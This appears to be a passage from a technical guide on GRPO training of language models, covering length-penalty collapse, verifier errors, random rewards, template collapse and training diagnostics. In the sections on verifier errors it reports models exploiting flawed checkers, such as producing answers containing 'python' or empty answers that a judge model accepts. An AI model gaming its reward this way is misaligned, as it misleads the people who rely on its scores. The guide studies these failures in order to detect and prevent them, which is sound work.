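*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) blames the division by σ for a failure that occurs when developers train models to reason more briefly. At first, answers get shorter and accuracy holds. Then answers become too short for the reasoning they need, and accuracy falls sharply.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 maths problems for 1,200 steps, with groups of 16. Correct answers earned 1 plus a brevity bonus of up to 0.3. Wrong answers carried a length-dependent penalty with a weight of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. They ran the zero-weight setting twice and report one run for each of the others. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test set, averaging 5,553 tokens per answer.

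| Step | Weight 0, first run | Weight 0, second run | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 86.8% |
| 600 | 88.0% | 80.6% | 76.0% | 83.8% | 87.6% |
| 800 | 87.0% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| 1,200 | 84.4% | 59.6% | 65.8% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Tokens at step 1,200 | 2,255 | 591 | 901 | 991 | 1,453 |

Every run with a nonzero weight collapsed, and so did one of the two runs without a penalty on wrong answers. That collapsed zero-weight run ended with the shortest answers and the lowest accuracy of all five. These runs alone are weak evidence against the penalty, because if four of the five were going to collapse regardless of weight, the survivor would have been a zero-weight run 40% of the time. Lee and colleagues give more support by comparing all the reward designs they tested. They count eight collapses in eight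 cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers, and one in six without it. But the designs also differ in other ways, including how they reward correct answers.

In the proposed mechanism, the penalty in mixed groups pushes steadily toward shorter wrong answers. In all-wrong groups, σ approaches zero as the lengths converge, which supposedly makes the advantages diverge to infinity and causes explosive updates.

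The second part cannot be right, because no advantage can exceed 3.87 when G = 16. In their formal result, Lee and colleagues consider two wrong answers of different lengths and correctly find advantages of +1 and −1. They then argue that the advantages diverge by letting σ shrink while holding the difference between the two lengths fixed. But for two rollouts, σ is always half the difference in reward, so the two shrink together and the advantages stay at +1 and −1. In practice, ε eventually dominates the denominator, and the advantages fall to zero.

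A weaker version of the explanation still holds. When a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, a length term of any weight produces advantages of ordinary size, which would explain how a weight of 0.01 could do as much damage as one of 0.10. But all-wrong groups are probably not the main source. Lee and colleagues estimate that they make up 2.8% of groups of 16 for a problem with a solve rate of p = 0.2. All-correct groups make up 44% at p = 0.95, and this model started with high accuracy on a similar test. In those groups, only the brevity bonus makes the rewards differ, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns those differences into full-size advantages. This happens in all five runs, including the zero-weight run that collapsed.

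The penalty in the theoretical argument grows with length, but the reward formulas listed for the experiments subtract the weight times (1 − length/maximum), which penalizes short wrong answers most and would encourage longer ones. If the code followed those formulas, the penalty on wrong answers worked against the collapse. The run with the largest weight did hold its accuracy longest, which fits this reading, but with only one run per weight, the order could be due to chance.

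Lee and colleagues give the brevity bonus only to correct answers, measure length against a budget that follows the model's recent answers, and lower the bonus weight when accuracy drops. Their method reached 88.4% with 2,134 tokens per answer. Because division cancels the bonus weight in all-correct groups, lowering that weight can relieve the pressure only in groups that mix correct and incorrect answers. The result comes from one 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the weight adjustment may matter less than the other changes.

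### Averaged votes in a recommender

Li, Jiang and colleagues encountered the same problem with a reward that wasn't an added penalty. They trained models to answer Reddit requests for recommendations with a list of 20 titles. Most requests had replies from several people, each naming different titles. A title can be scored 1 if anyone named it and 0 otherwise, or it can get a graded reward equal to the fraction of repliers who named it. Their version of GRPO compares eight lists at each position, so every position has its own mean and σ.

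If one list has a title that one of 40 people named, and the other seven lists have no matches, the rewards are 0.025 and seven zeros. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful title an advantage of 2.47, ignoring ε, which is the same as if all 40 people had named it.

In a run with Llama-3.2-3B, training with the averaged reward failed after about 850 steps. The KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47, entropy rose from 0.28 to 7.6, and the answers grew from 150 tokens to more than 400. In a run with the same per-group division by σ but a binary reward based on one replier at a time, the KL divergence stayed between 0.3 and 0.6. With the averaged reward and one σ for the whole batch, training continued to improve past the point where the first run failed, although the KL divergence still spiked to as much as 10.6. These comparisons suggest that the failure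 needed both the graded reward and the per-group division.

Later runs complicate this conclusion. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B three times with the averaged reward and per-group division, adding small rewards and a token limit that kept the lists near 20 titles. Two runs stayed stable, but the third had a KL divergence of 392.5 in one ten-step window, with values near 0.4 on either side. They evaluated that run at a checkpoint from before the spike. On average, the three runs found 22.4% of the titles people had named, compared with 22.5% for the binary reward. In the one run that allows a direct comparison, per-group division scored 0.58 percentage points higher than a batch-wide σ. Because the model and the control of list length had both changed, it is unclear from these runs what prevented the earlier failure. Li, Jiang and colleagues treat the 40-fold amplification as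 a worst case.

Another of their experiments showed that per-group division can hurt performance without any dramatic failure. They averaged the reward over one, two, four or all of the repliers. Averaging over more repliers lets rewards differ by smaller amounts. With one fixed scale for all groups, the share of named titles that the model found on validation data rose at each step, from 23.5% to 24.9%. With per-group division, it rose from 24.0% to 24.7% with four repliers, then fell to 23.7% with all of them. The researchers think this is probably because division inflates the smallest reward differences, which occur in requests with many repliers. This experiment drew those requests more often, while the stable Qwen runs drew all requests equally often.

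## Updates driven by lucky answers, faulty checks and penalty terms

Binary rewards avoid the tiny reward differences that GRPO magnifies when it divides by σ, but they don't guarantee a useful update. A rollout can earn a 1 through a lucky guess or a verifier error, and GRPO then reinforces whatever that rollout contains. Penalty terms can also change the weights when the rewards carry no information.

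### Lone successes and guessing

In a group of 16, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* objects to this weight on tasks where a model can be right without reasoning. The paper splits the solve rate into two parts:

p = p_r + (1 − p_r) p_g

Here p_r is the probability that the model reasons its way to the correct answer, and p_g is the probability that it is still correct when it does not, for example because it picked an option at random. On a four-option question, p_g is about 0.25. If p_r is 0.1, the solve rate is 0.325, and 69% of the correct answers are guesses. GRPO gives these guesses the same advantage as the reasoned answers.

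A model guessing among four options would average four correct answers in 16. A single correct answer is therefore worse than chance, yet GRPO still gives it an advantage of 3.87. Guessing produces exactly one correct answer in 16 only about 5% of the time, and any ability to reason makes this rarer.

Lucky guesses add noise, but even with this weight, GRPO discourages guessing on average as long as reasoning sometimes works. Advantages in a group sum to zero, and in a mixed group every rollout that reasons correctly gets a positive one, so the remaining rollouts must average below zero. With the numbers above and a large group, a correct guess gets +1.44 and a wrong one −0.69. Since three guesses in four are wrong, guesses average −0.16. The risk is greater when p_r is near zero and the model has no better strategy to reinforce. If a narrow dataset repeats the same prompts, the updates may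 then teach the model the correct option for each.

The paper extends the argument to the MATH dataset, where it classifies 55.95% of 7,399 problems as having answers from a small set, using a guess rate of only 0.5% as the threshold. Integers from −10 to 10 make up 24% of the problems and have a guess rate of 4.8%, while other integers up to 100 in magnitude make up 23% and have a guess rate of 0.5%. The paper's guess rates average about 1.5% over the whole dataset. The paper also puts the score for choosing randomly among the ten most common answers at 20.6%, which is impossible because the most common answer, 2, is correct for only 2.69% of the problems. The 20.6% is presumably the share of problems that have one of those ten answers, so a random choice among them would score about 2.1%.

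One argument for giving a rare success a large weight, which builds on Youssef Mroueh's 2025 analysis of GRPO's weighting, is that a lucky guess is unlikely on open-ended problems. Whether this holds depends on how far the solve rate exceeds the guess rate. If one in 16 answers is correct, reasoning produced about 98% of the correct answers when the guess rate is 0.1%, but only about a quarter when it is 4.8%. On a narrow task, the answer format gives a rough idea of the guess rate, which is close to zero for a long database query and about 50% for a yes-or-no label.

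### SignBalance

The paper's alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct rollout an advantage of 1. If k of the G rollouts are correct, each wrong one gets −k/(G − k), so the advantages still sum to zero. These values equal GRPO's advantages multiplied by √(k/(G − k)). SignBalance therefore leaves the direction of a group's update unchanged and alters only its size:

g = (k/G)(s₊ − s₋)

GRPO has σ in place of k/G. The table compares the two methods for groups of 16.

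| Correct out of 16 | GRPO: correct, wrong | SignBalance: correct, wrong | GRPO group weight (σ) | SignBalance group weight (k/G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87, −0.26 | +1, −0.07 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73, −0.58 | +1, −0.33 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 8 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26, −3.87 | +1, −15 | 0.24 | 0.94 |

The magnitude of a SignBalance advantage is independent of the group's mix of right and wrong answers only for correct rollouts, although the paper describes it as independent in general. A lone wrong answer gets an advantage of −15, almost four times GRPO's figure. In effect, the method shifts weight from hard prompts to easy ones. This weakens updates from lucky guesses and real breakthroughs on hard prompts equally. It also makes a verifier's error much more harmful when it rejects a correct answer in an otherwise all-correct group.

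In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with groups of 16 and tested it on eight maths benchmarks, four with open answers and four with answers from a small set. The comparison included Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by σ, and DAPO, which keeps GRPO's advantage formula but discards unanimous groups and changes the clipping.

| Method | Open answers | Small answer sets | All eight |
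|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.95 | 38.53 | 34.24 |
| Dr. GRPO | 29.91 | 38.56 | 34.23 |
| DAPO | 29.74 | 42.80 | 36.27 |
| SignBalance | 30.14 | 43.07 | 36.61 |

Nearly all of SignBalance's gain over GRPO came from the tests with small answer sets, which fits the guessing explanation. But DAPO gained almost as much while giving lone successes their full weight. A lone success has 3.87 times the weight of a correct answer in an evenly split group under GRPO, and Dr. GRPO reduces this to 1.88 times but showed no gain. The weight given to lone successes may therefore explain little of the difference between methods.

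The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint by its average on these same tests. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a GRPO run, accuracy on three of the tests with small answer sets had an average standard deviation of 2.7 points. SignBalance stayed ahead of GRPO through most of training, so checkpoint choice probably doesn't explain that gap, but its 0.34-point lead over DAPO is too small to mean much. On MATH-500, SignBalance scored 53.6%, below GRPO's 56.6%. Larger models showed smaller gains over the baseline, from 42.80 to 43.78 for a 3-billion-parameter model on another set of maths tests and from 36.00 to 37.80 for a 7-billion-parameter search agent.

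### When the verifier makes random mistakes

If a verifier wrongly accepts one answer in a group of eight wrong answers, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. Without the mistake, all eight rewards would have been equal and would have had no effect. If the verifier instead rejects one of eight correct answers, the rejected answer gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each.

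Even a low verifier error rate can affect many groups. On a prompt that the model never solves, a verifier that randomly accepts 1% of wrong answers creates at least one false success in 8% of groups of eight. At a 5% error rate, the share rises to 34%.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. They describe random errors with two rates: ρ⁺, the probability of accepting a wrong answer, and ρ⁻, the probability of rejecting a correct one. On average, a correct answer then earns more than a wrong one by

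J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Subtracting the group mean removes any reward that right and wrong answers share. Random checking errors therefore multiply the useful part of the update by J, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Learning slows as J falls, stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative.

Dividing by σ adds another factor, because errors also change the spread of the rewards. For a large group, the expected update is

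g = J p(1 − p)(s₊ − s₋) / σ̃

where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the rewards that the faulty verifier returns. The next table shows the size of this update as a share of the update with a perfect verifier.

| Solve rate p | Verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers | Verifier rejects 10% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 56% |

J is 0.9 in every cell, yet false positives do far more damage on hard prompts, and false negatives do far more on easy ones. At p = 0.05, two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. This may help explain a coding experiment in the survey, in which J was 0.3 and the model scored only 20.8 with a clean verifier. The score fell to 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and to 14.6 when most were false positives.

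The distribution of errors within groups also matters. In coding experiments by Plesner and colleagues, according to Gupta and Joshi, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within two points of a clean run's, whereas flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's formula may explain the difference. Flipping every reward in a unanimous group leaves it unanimous, so all its advantages are zero, while flipping one creates a lone success or failure with the largest possible advantage in magnitude.

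Tolerance for reward noise also varies by model. Another study in the survey flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. That study used PPO, so it is only indirect evidence about GRPO.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Random false positives reward different text each time, so their effects partly cancel, but a checker that always accepts the same flaw keeps reinforcing it. If one rollout in eight contains the flaw and the rest are wrong answers that the checker rejects, the flawed rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. This makes the flaw more common, and later groups reward it again. Once all eight rollouts contain the flaw, they all earn 1, so their advantages are zero and the rewards no longer push the model back toward correct answers.

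Egashira and colleagues added deliberate flaws to a verifier for arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy ended at 0.6% when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean verifier. When the verifier instead accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model already triggered the flaw and how much advantage it gained by doing so.

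Some failures occur even when no one has deliberately introduced a flaw. In one experiment on MATH with a language model as the judge, five of ten runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. By contrast, weak unit tests for short programming problems raised the training reward without changing accuracy on held-out problems. False positives did not become more common over 800 steps, apparently because the model did not learn a reliable way to produce them.

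For a narrow task, the verifier's typical error depends on what it checks. Programs that match a final answer err mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. In the survey, their precision on maths is at least 99%, but their average recall is 86% to 93%, so they miss up to one correct answer in seven. Test suites more often err by accepting wrong programs. If a verifier always rejects a certain format, this can also change how the model answers. In one experiment, a model began to answer in Chinese because the verifier rejected English.

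### Training on random rewards

Rewards that have nothing to do with the answers can still improve a model's accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each rollout a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. After GRPO training on these rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

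The result also held when the researchers rewarded only one answer in a thousand, although the gain took longer. Almost every group must then have been unanimous, and almost all the others had a single rewarded answer, which received the maximum advantage. A model can therefore improve on a benchmark while training almost entirely on single, arbitrarily rewarded answers.

Training mostly strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the untrained model start with "Let's solve this using Python" achieved much of the same benefit, raising its score to 64.4%. This supports the argument by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu that a claimed gain in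 reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves with the untrained model.

It is harder to explain why random rewards favour any habit, because a random advantage is as likely to be positive as negative and should have no effect on average. Rulin Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping removes the gradient pushing it higher, while a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They derive that clipping makes the average gradient nonzero and argue that this gradient favours what the model already tends to do. When they disabled clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although results varied widely between runs and some improved by chance. Their explanation requires several updates per batch, so it does not apply to TRL's default of one.

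*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) agrees that clipping plays a role but disputes what it amplifies. In this account, Qwen's original training data included MATH-500 problems, and random rewards helped the model retrieve the memorized answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards brought no meaningful gain on newly generated ten-step calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization account by identifying particular layers where the model switches from reasoning to recall.

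Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive limits on the clipping effect and conclude that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. Clipping lowers entropy, which makes answers more predictable, but they find that lower entropy alone does not improve accuracy. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, and memorized Qwen answers cannot explain those gains. These findings conflict with the earlier Llama results, and the studies differ in models, prompts and clipping, so the cause remains unsettled.

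Whatever the mechanism, a higher benchmark score after GRPO training does not prove that the model learned anything from the verifier. Gupta and Joshi recommend running a baseline with random rewards and using tests written after the model's training data was collected.

### What penalty terms do when rewards agree

A KL penalty or an entropy bonus (which makes the model's next-token probabilities more even) can still change the weights when every answer in a group gets the same reward. Neither depends on which answers were correct.

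*RAGEN-2* measured how much rewards and penalty terms each contributed to the gradient when training language model agents on multi-step tasks. It sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance. The reward gradient grew steadily from the lowest bucket to the highest, while the combined gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same. Penalty terms therefore made up a larger share of the update for prompts with little reward variance.

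The paper is inconsistent about the lowest bucket. Its text describes the reward gradient there as nearly vanishing, but the caption for the same measurements describes substantial gradients with almost no useful signal. The difference matters for GRPO. Without division by σ, the expected reward gradient obeys

‖g‖ ≤ σ √E‖s‖²

where s is a rollout's score vector, so the gradient must shrink as the rewards become more alike. Dividing by σ cancels the σ on the right and removes that guarantee. In GRPO, penalty terms are certain to take over only when a group is exactly unanimous or ε dominates the denominator.

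For updates divided by σ, the paper's lower bound on the noise is

E‖ĝ − g‖² ≥ (1/G)(τ²/σ²) E‖s‖²

where ĝ is the gradient estimated from G rollouts, g is its expected value and τ² is the variance of random errors in the reward. As the true differences between answers shrink, σ² falls toward τ² and the bound rises. It can't grow without limit, because σ² includes τ² and the ratio never exceeds 1. For a deterministic verifier, τ² is zero and the bound says nothing.

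### Reasoning that ignores the prompt

*RAGEN-2* connects low reward variance to a failure it calls template collapse, in which the model's reasoning still varies between rollouts but no longer depends on the prompt. For instance, a model that extracts data from invoices might say in many different ways that every field must be checked, without mentioning anything on the invoice.

Entropy cannot reveal this problem, as a standard identity shows:

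H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning Z across all prompts X. H(Z | X) is the variety among rollouts for the same prompt, and the mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. H(Z | X) can stay high while mutual information falls toward zero. In the training runs, mutual information fell well before the success rate did, so it may give early warning of a drop in success.

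To test whether reward variance matters, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each step started with eight prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt. The researchers then ranked the prompts by reward variance, and each of four separate runs used only one quarter of them. The prompt-dependence score in the table estimates mutual information.

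| Quarter of prompts used | Reward variance | Success rate | Prompt dependence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Training on prompts with high reward variance clearly produced better results, and using only the top quarter beat the 12.9% reached with all the prompts. The paper describes success as falling steadily from the highest quarter to the lowest, but the bottom two quarters are essentially tied. Entropy was almost as high in the lowest quarter as in the highest, even though the lowest quarter's reasoning depended least on the prompt.

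The experiment does not show that penalty terms caused the decline, because low-variance prompts provide little training signal even without a penalty. The paper also proves that a model kept close to its reference keeps a similar dependence on the prompt, which makes the KL penalty an unlikely cause. An entropy bonus is more plausible, because it can increase variety within each prompt without making the reasoning for different prompts more distinct. But in one comparison, prompt dependence fell sharply in the baseline and stayed stable in runs that used either KL or entropy regularization as a remedy. Repeating the four runs with both terms removed would be a more direct test.

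The baseline success rate of 12.9% also matches the paper's PPO result rather than its GRPO result (12.1%), so the four runs probably used PPO. GRPO divides by σ, which would give low-variance groups more influence and could change the outcome.

### Whether Adam enlarges weak gradients

The optimizer also affects how far a weak gradient moves the weights. Adam, a common choice for training language models, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, it changes the weight by

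step = η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is again a small constant. If every gradient in a run were 100 times smaller, m and √v would both be 100 times smaller, and the step would stay the same as long as √v remained much larger than ε. Adam can therefore turn consistently weak gradients into full-size steps. When half of every batch is unanimous, for example, it largely restores the size of the update, but it cannot restore the missing information.

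If gradients shrink partway through a run, however, Adam's updates shrink too and recover slowly. *RAGEN-2* trained with Adam's usual settings, under which v keeps 99.9% of its value at each step. If a weight's gradient suddenly becomes 100 times weaker but keeps its sign, the weight moves at about 1% of its former rate once m has adjusted, after a few dozen steps. The rate is still only 1.6% after 1,000 steps and takes about 9,200 steps to reach 71%. Many of the runs described so far lasted 300 to 1,200 steps, too short for much rescaling. If v instead keeps 95% of its value at each step, the rate reaches 71% in only about 180 steps.

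The danger is therefore greatest when gradients are weak from the start, or when v adapts quickly and most groups have identical rewards for a long stretch. A KL penalty contributes nothing at the start if the model matches its reference, but an entropy bonus can act immediately. The *RAGEN-2* experiments did not measure how much Adam enlarged the penalty gradients, so these figures show what could happen under the formula, not how often it harms a real run.

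## What to log, and how to tell the causes apart

A stalled run can have an ordinary loss curve and a steady average reward, because neither measures how rewards differ within a group. The numbers that do reveal a stall are mostly free, since the trainer already has them in memory. This order starts with the cheapest:

1. At every step, log the share of groups that are all wrong and the share that are all correct, using only the verifier's reward.
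2. At every step, log the distribution of σ in the mixed groups.
3. For every prompt, keep a running count of attempts and successes.
4. At every step, log token entropy, answer length and the share of answers that hit the token limit.
5. Every 50 steps or so, measure the gradient from the rewards separately from the gradient of the KL penalty and entropy bonus.

### Why the loss and average reward can look healthy

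When the trainer makes one update per batch, every probability ratio equals 1 when it computes the loss. GRPO's original loss is then minus the average advantage, plus any KL penalty. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so the reward part of the loss is zero for both mixed and unanimous groups, and only the gradient differs. A user described this in a support forum post titled *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, where the loss stayed at zero although the reward and the gradient norm did not.

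The formula that Hugging Face now documents for TRL averages over tokens, which gives longer answers more weight. In the worked group with two correct answers out of eight, the loss is +0.19 if the correct answers have 300 tokens each and the wrong ones 500, and −0.25 if the lengths are swapped. The printed loss therefore depends on which answers are longer and doesn't show whether the model is improving.

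The average reward, like the average solve rate, doesn't show how many groups are unanimous. If the model always solves four prompts in a batch and never solves the other four, the average is 0.5, the same as if all eight groups were evenly split.

The reward's standard deviation can mislead in the same way. Verma treats a fall toward zero as a sign that the groups have stopped disagreeing, which holds if the figure comes from within each group. TRL's `reward_std` covers the full batch. For groups of equal size,

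batch variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

The first batch has 0 + 0.25 and the second has 0.25 + 0, so `reward_std` is 0.5 for both.

### The Advantage Collapse Rate

In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues define the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) for a batch of N groups as

ACR = (1/N) Σⱼ 1[σⱼ < τ]

The bracketed term is 1 if the standard deviation σ of group j is below a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. They set τ to 0.000001, which also counts groups whose σ is slightly above zero because of rounding. With binary rewards, the rate is the share of groups whose samples all get the same reward. TRL logs a similar figure as `frac_reward_zero_std`.

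Small reward terms can make this metric misleading. In the earlier example of eight wrong answers with a length penalty, σ was 0.0001, or 100 times the threshold. The group would count as healthy even though its rewards differ only because of length. Computing the rate from the verifier's reward alone avoids this.

The rate also needs to be split into all-wrong and all-correct groups, which can be told apart by their average reward. In a run with Qwen3-4B and groups of eight, *CAST* (2026) recorded 31.3% of groups as all wrong and 20.2% as all correct. From the combined 51.5% alone, you couldn't distinguish this run from one in which the model had mastered half of its prompts.

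Values from single steps are noisy. With eight groups per step and a true rate of 40%, the measured share has a standard error of 17 percentage points. Averaging over 100 steps reduces the error to less than two points.

A fixed alarm threshold is hard to justify. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, a documentation page about GRPO for diffusion models, treats a share that stays above 0.5 as a sign of saturated rewards or badly chosen difficulty, but several of the language-model runs described earlier exceeded 0.5 and still improved. A rise from the run's starting level is more informative, especially a rise in the all-correct share, which shows that a narrow dataset is running out of useful prompts.

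### Early collapse and final accuracy

To test whether the rate predicts results, He and colleagues compared 245 configurations, covering five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. They averaged each run's rate over the first 100 steps and compared it with final accuracy on MATH-500. The correlation was r = −0.785. A straight line explained 61.7% of the variance in accuracy (R² = 0.617):

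final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × ACR

A rate 10 percentage points higher therefore went with accuracy about three points lower.

Model size and difficulty can affect both the rate of unanimous groups and accuracy, so this correlation does not show that unanimous groups caused the lower accuracy. When the researchers varied model size alone, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models had unanimous-group rates above 0.70 and accuracy below 35%, while models of 3 to 14 billion parameters had rates below 0.40 and accuracy above 50%. Larger models tend to score higher on MATH-500 whatever happens in training, so this pattern would produce a negative correlation even if unanimous groups did no harm.

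The paper's main results suggest that model size matters a lot. The equation predicts 43% accuracy for a 14-billion-parameter model with an average rate of 0.28, but the model scored 72.5%. It predicts 38% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a rate of 0.45, which scored 24.6%. Those rates may cover more than the first 100 steps, but that is unlikely to explain a 29-point error. Leaving out a direct effect of size would make the equation underestimate the large model and overestimate the small one, as it does here.

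Varying the group size is closer to a causal test, because the model and prompts stay the same. Raising G from 2 to 8 lowered the rate from 0.52 to 0.20, and accuracy improved. However, larger groups also provide more rollouts per prompt and a more precise group mean, either of which could improve accuracy.

A lower rate doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, from 0.1 to 1.0 steadily lowered the rate from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy peaked between 0.3 and 0.5, so tuning temperature only to minimize the rate would have led to the wrong setting. He et al. also lowered the rate directly by adding virtual samples, but that method, covered later, changes the update too.

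The study supports using the rate to decide which runs to examine more closely after 100 steps. Comparing rates is safest between runs with the same model and task.

### Spread and solve rates

A mixed group of eight with binary rewards can have only four values of σ: 0.331, 0.433, 0.484 and 0.5. A histogram of the number of correct answers per group contains the same information and also shows whether groups lean toward right or wrong. For graded rewards, σ is the better measure, and a cluster of values near zero may mean that dividing by σ is enlarging trivial differences. The average σ can fall long before any group becomes exactly unanimous, so verl-omni recommends it as the earlier warning.

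*RAGEN-2* took reward variance over the first ten iterations as a baseline and stopped training when variance stayed below 10% of it for five consecutive iterations. This rule is better suited to ending a run than to giving an early warning, because it triggers late on binary tasks. If every prompt starts with a success rate of p = 0.5, the variance p(1 − p) falls to a tenth of its initial value only at p = 0.974, when 81% of groups of eight have identical rewards.

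The solve rate p of each prompt can be used to check the observed unanimous share against the expected share, which is the average of p^G + (1 − p)^G over the prompts. Bay and Yearick provide a small diagnostic script with their formulas. The solve rates should come from separate samples, because with only a few rollouts per prompt, too many estimates will be 0 or 1.

Data from He and colleagues show why the comparison is useful. They selected training problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 30% to 50% of the time, so no more than about 6% of groups of eight should have been unanimous at the start. When they trained the same model, an average of 40% of groups were unanimous. In a breakdown over five runs, 24.8% of groups were all wrong and 15.2% were all correct. Learning could explain the extra all-correct groups, but it should have made all-wrong groups rarer. Possible explanations include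 noisy estimates of the original solve rates and different sampling settings in training. In a live run, a gap this large would justify checking both before changing the algorithm.

Eight rollouts are too few to label a prompt as hard. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied 1,023 maths prompts with Qwen2.5-0.5B and called a prompt hard if its solve rate was at most 10%. They asked how well two separate evaluations of the same model would agree, dividing the number of prompts both evaluations labelled hard by the number at least one labelled hard.

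| Rollouts per prompt | Agreement on the hard set |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 (predicted) |
| 16 | 0.73 (predicted) |
| 40 | 0.85 (measured) |
| 64 | 0.87 (measured) |
| 128 | 0.88 (measured) |

Agreement improves slowly because many prompts lie close to the 10% threshold. Reaching 0.90 would take a projected 242 rollouts per prompt. These figures come from only one small model and dataset, but they are a reason not to permanently remove a prompt after one or two bad groups.

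Pooling all 128 rollouts into one estimate gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting them into four blocks and requiring every block to label the prompt hard gave 0.79. A running count of successes therefore works better than a series of hard-or-not labels. During training, the count should give more weight to recent attempts, because the solve rate changes as the model changes.

### Entropy, secondary rewards and gradients

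Entropy helps distinguish a difficult prompt from a policy that puts almost all its probability on one answer. Verma describes entropy collapse as a fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05, typically between steps 20 and 50, with rollouts in a group becoming identical. The unanimous share rises in both cases, but the text can remain varied when prompts are merely too hard or too easy.

As a starting point, Verma suggests acting when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. This threshold comes from one practitioner's experience. Answer length is also worth logging, since it fell before accuracy did in the length-penalty runs described earlier.

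Secondary rewards, such as bonuses for brevity or correct formatting, need their own measurement. If t is the verifier's reward for a rollout and s is the sum of its other reward terms, the advantage splits exactly into two parts:

A = (t − mean t) / (σ + ε) + (s − mean s) / (σ + ε)

Both parts use the σ of the total reward. For the all-wrong group with a length penalty, the verifier's part is zero and the length part is ±0.99. Logging the average magnitude of each part shows how much of the update comes from the task. TRL records the mean and standard deviation of each reward function, but those don't measure how much each function contributes within a group.

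KL penalties and entropy bonuses are added to the loss separately from the advantage, so measuring their effect requires looking at gradients. On one saved batch, the trainer can compute the gradient of the reward term, record its norm, clear it, and do the same for the KL and entropy terms, without updating the weights. The total gradient norm doesn't show how much comes from each source. If it stays steady while the reward gradient shrinks, the KL and entropy terms account for more of the update. A run with no KL penalty or entropy bonus can skip this step.

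### Testing whether the reasoning depends on the prompt

None of these measurements would reliably detect template collapse, the loss of prompt dependence described earlier. The monitor in *RAGEN-2* tests for it by measuring how well the model's own probabilities identify the prompt that produced each piece of reasoning.

For a batch of P prompts, the monitor takes each sampled piece of reasoning Z and calculates its log-probability after every prompt in the batch. The simplest score is retrieval accuracy, the share of samples for which the true prompt gives the highest probability. If the reasoning ignores the prompt, accuracy falls to chance, which is 1/P, or 12.5% for eight prompts. A continuous score estimates mutual information per token by averaging

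(1/|Z|) [log p(Z | Xᵢ) − log((1/P) Σⱼ p(Z | Xⱼ))]

where Xᵢ is the true prompt and |Z| is the number of tokens. If Z is equally likely after every prompt, the two logarithms are equal and the score is zero. If Z is possible only after its true prompt, the bracket reaches its maximum, log P, which is 2.08 for eight prompts. Scores from different batch sizes are therefore not comparable. Shorter reasoning can also raise the score, because the formula divides by length.

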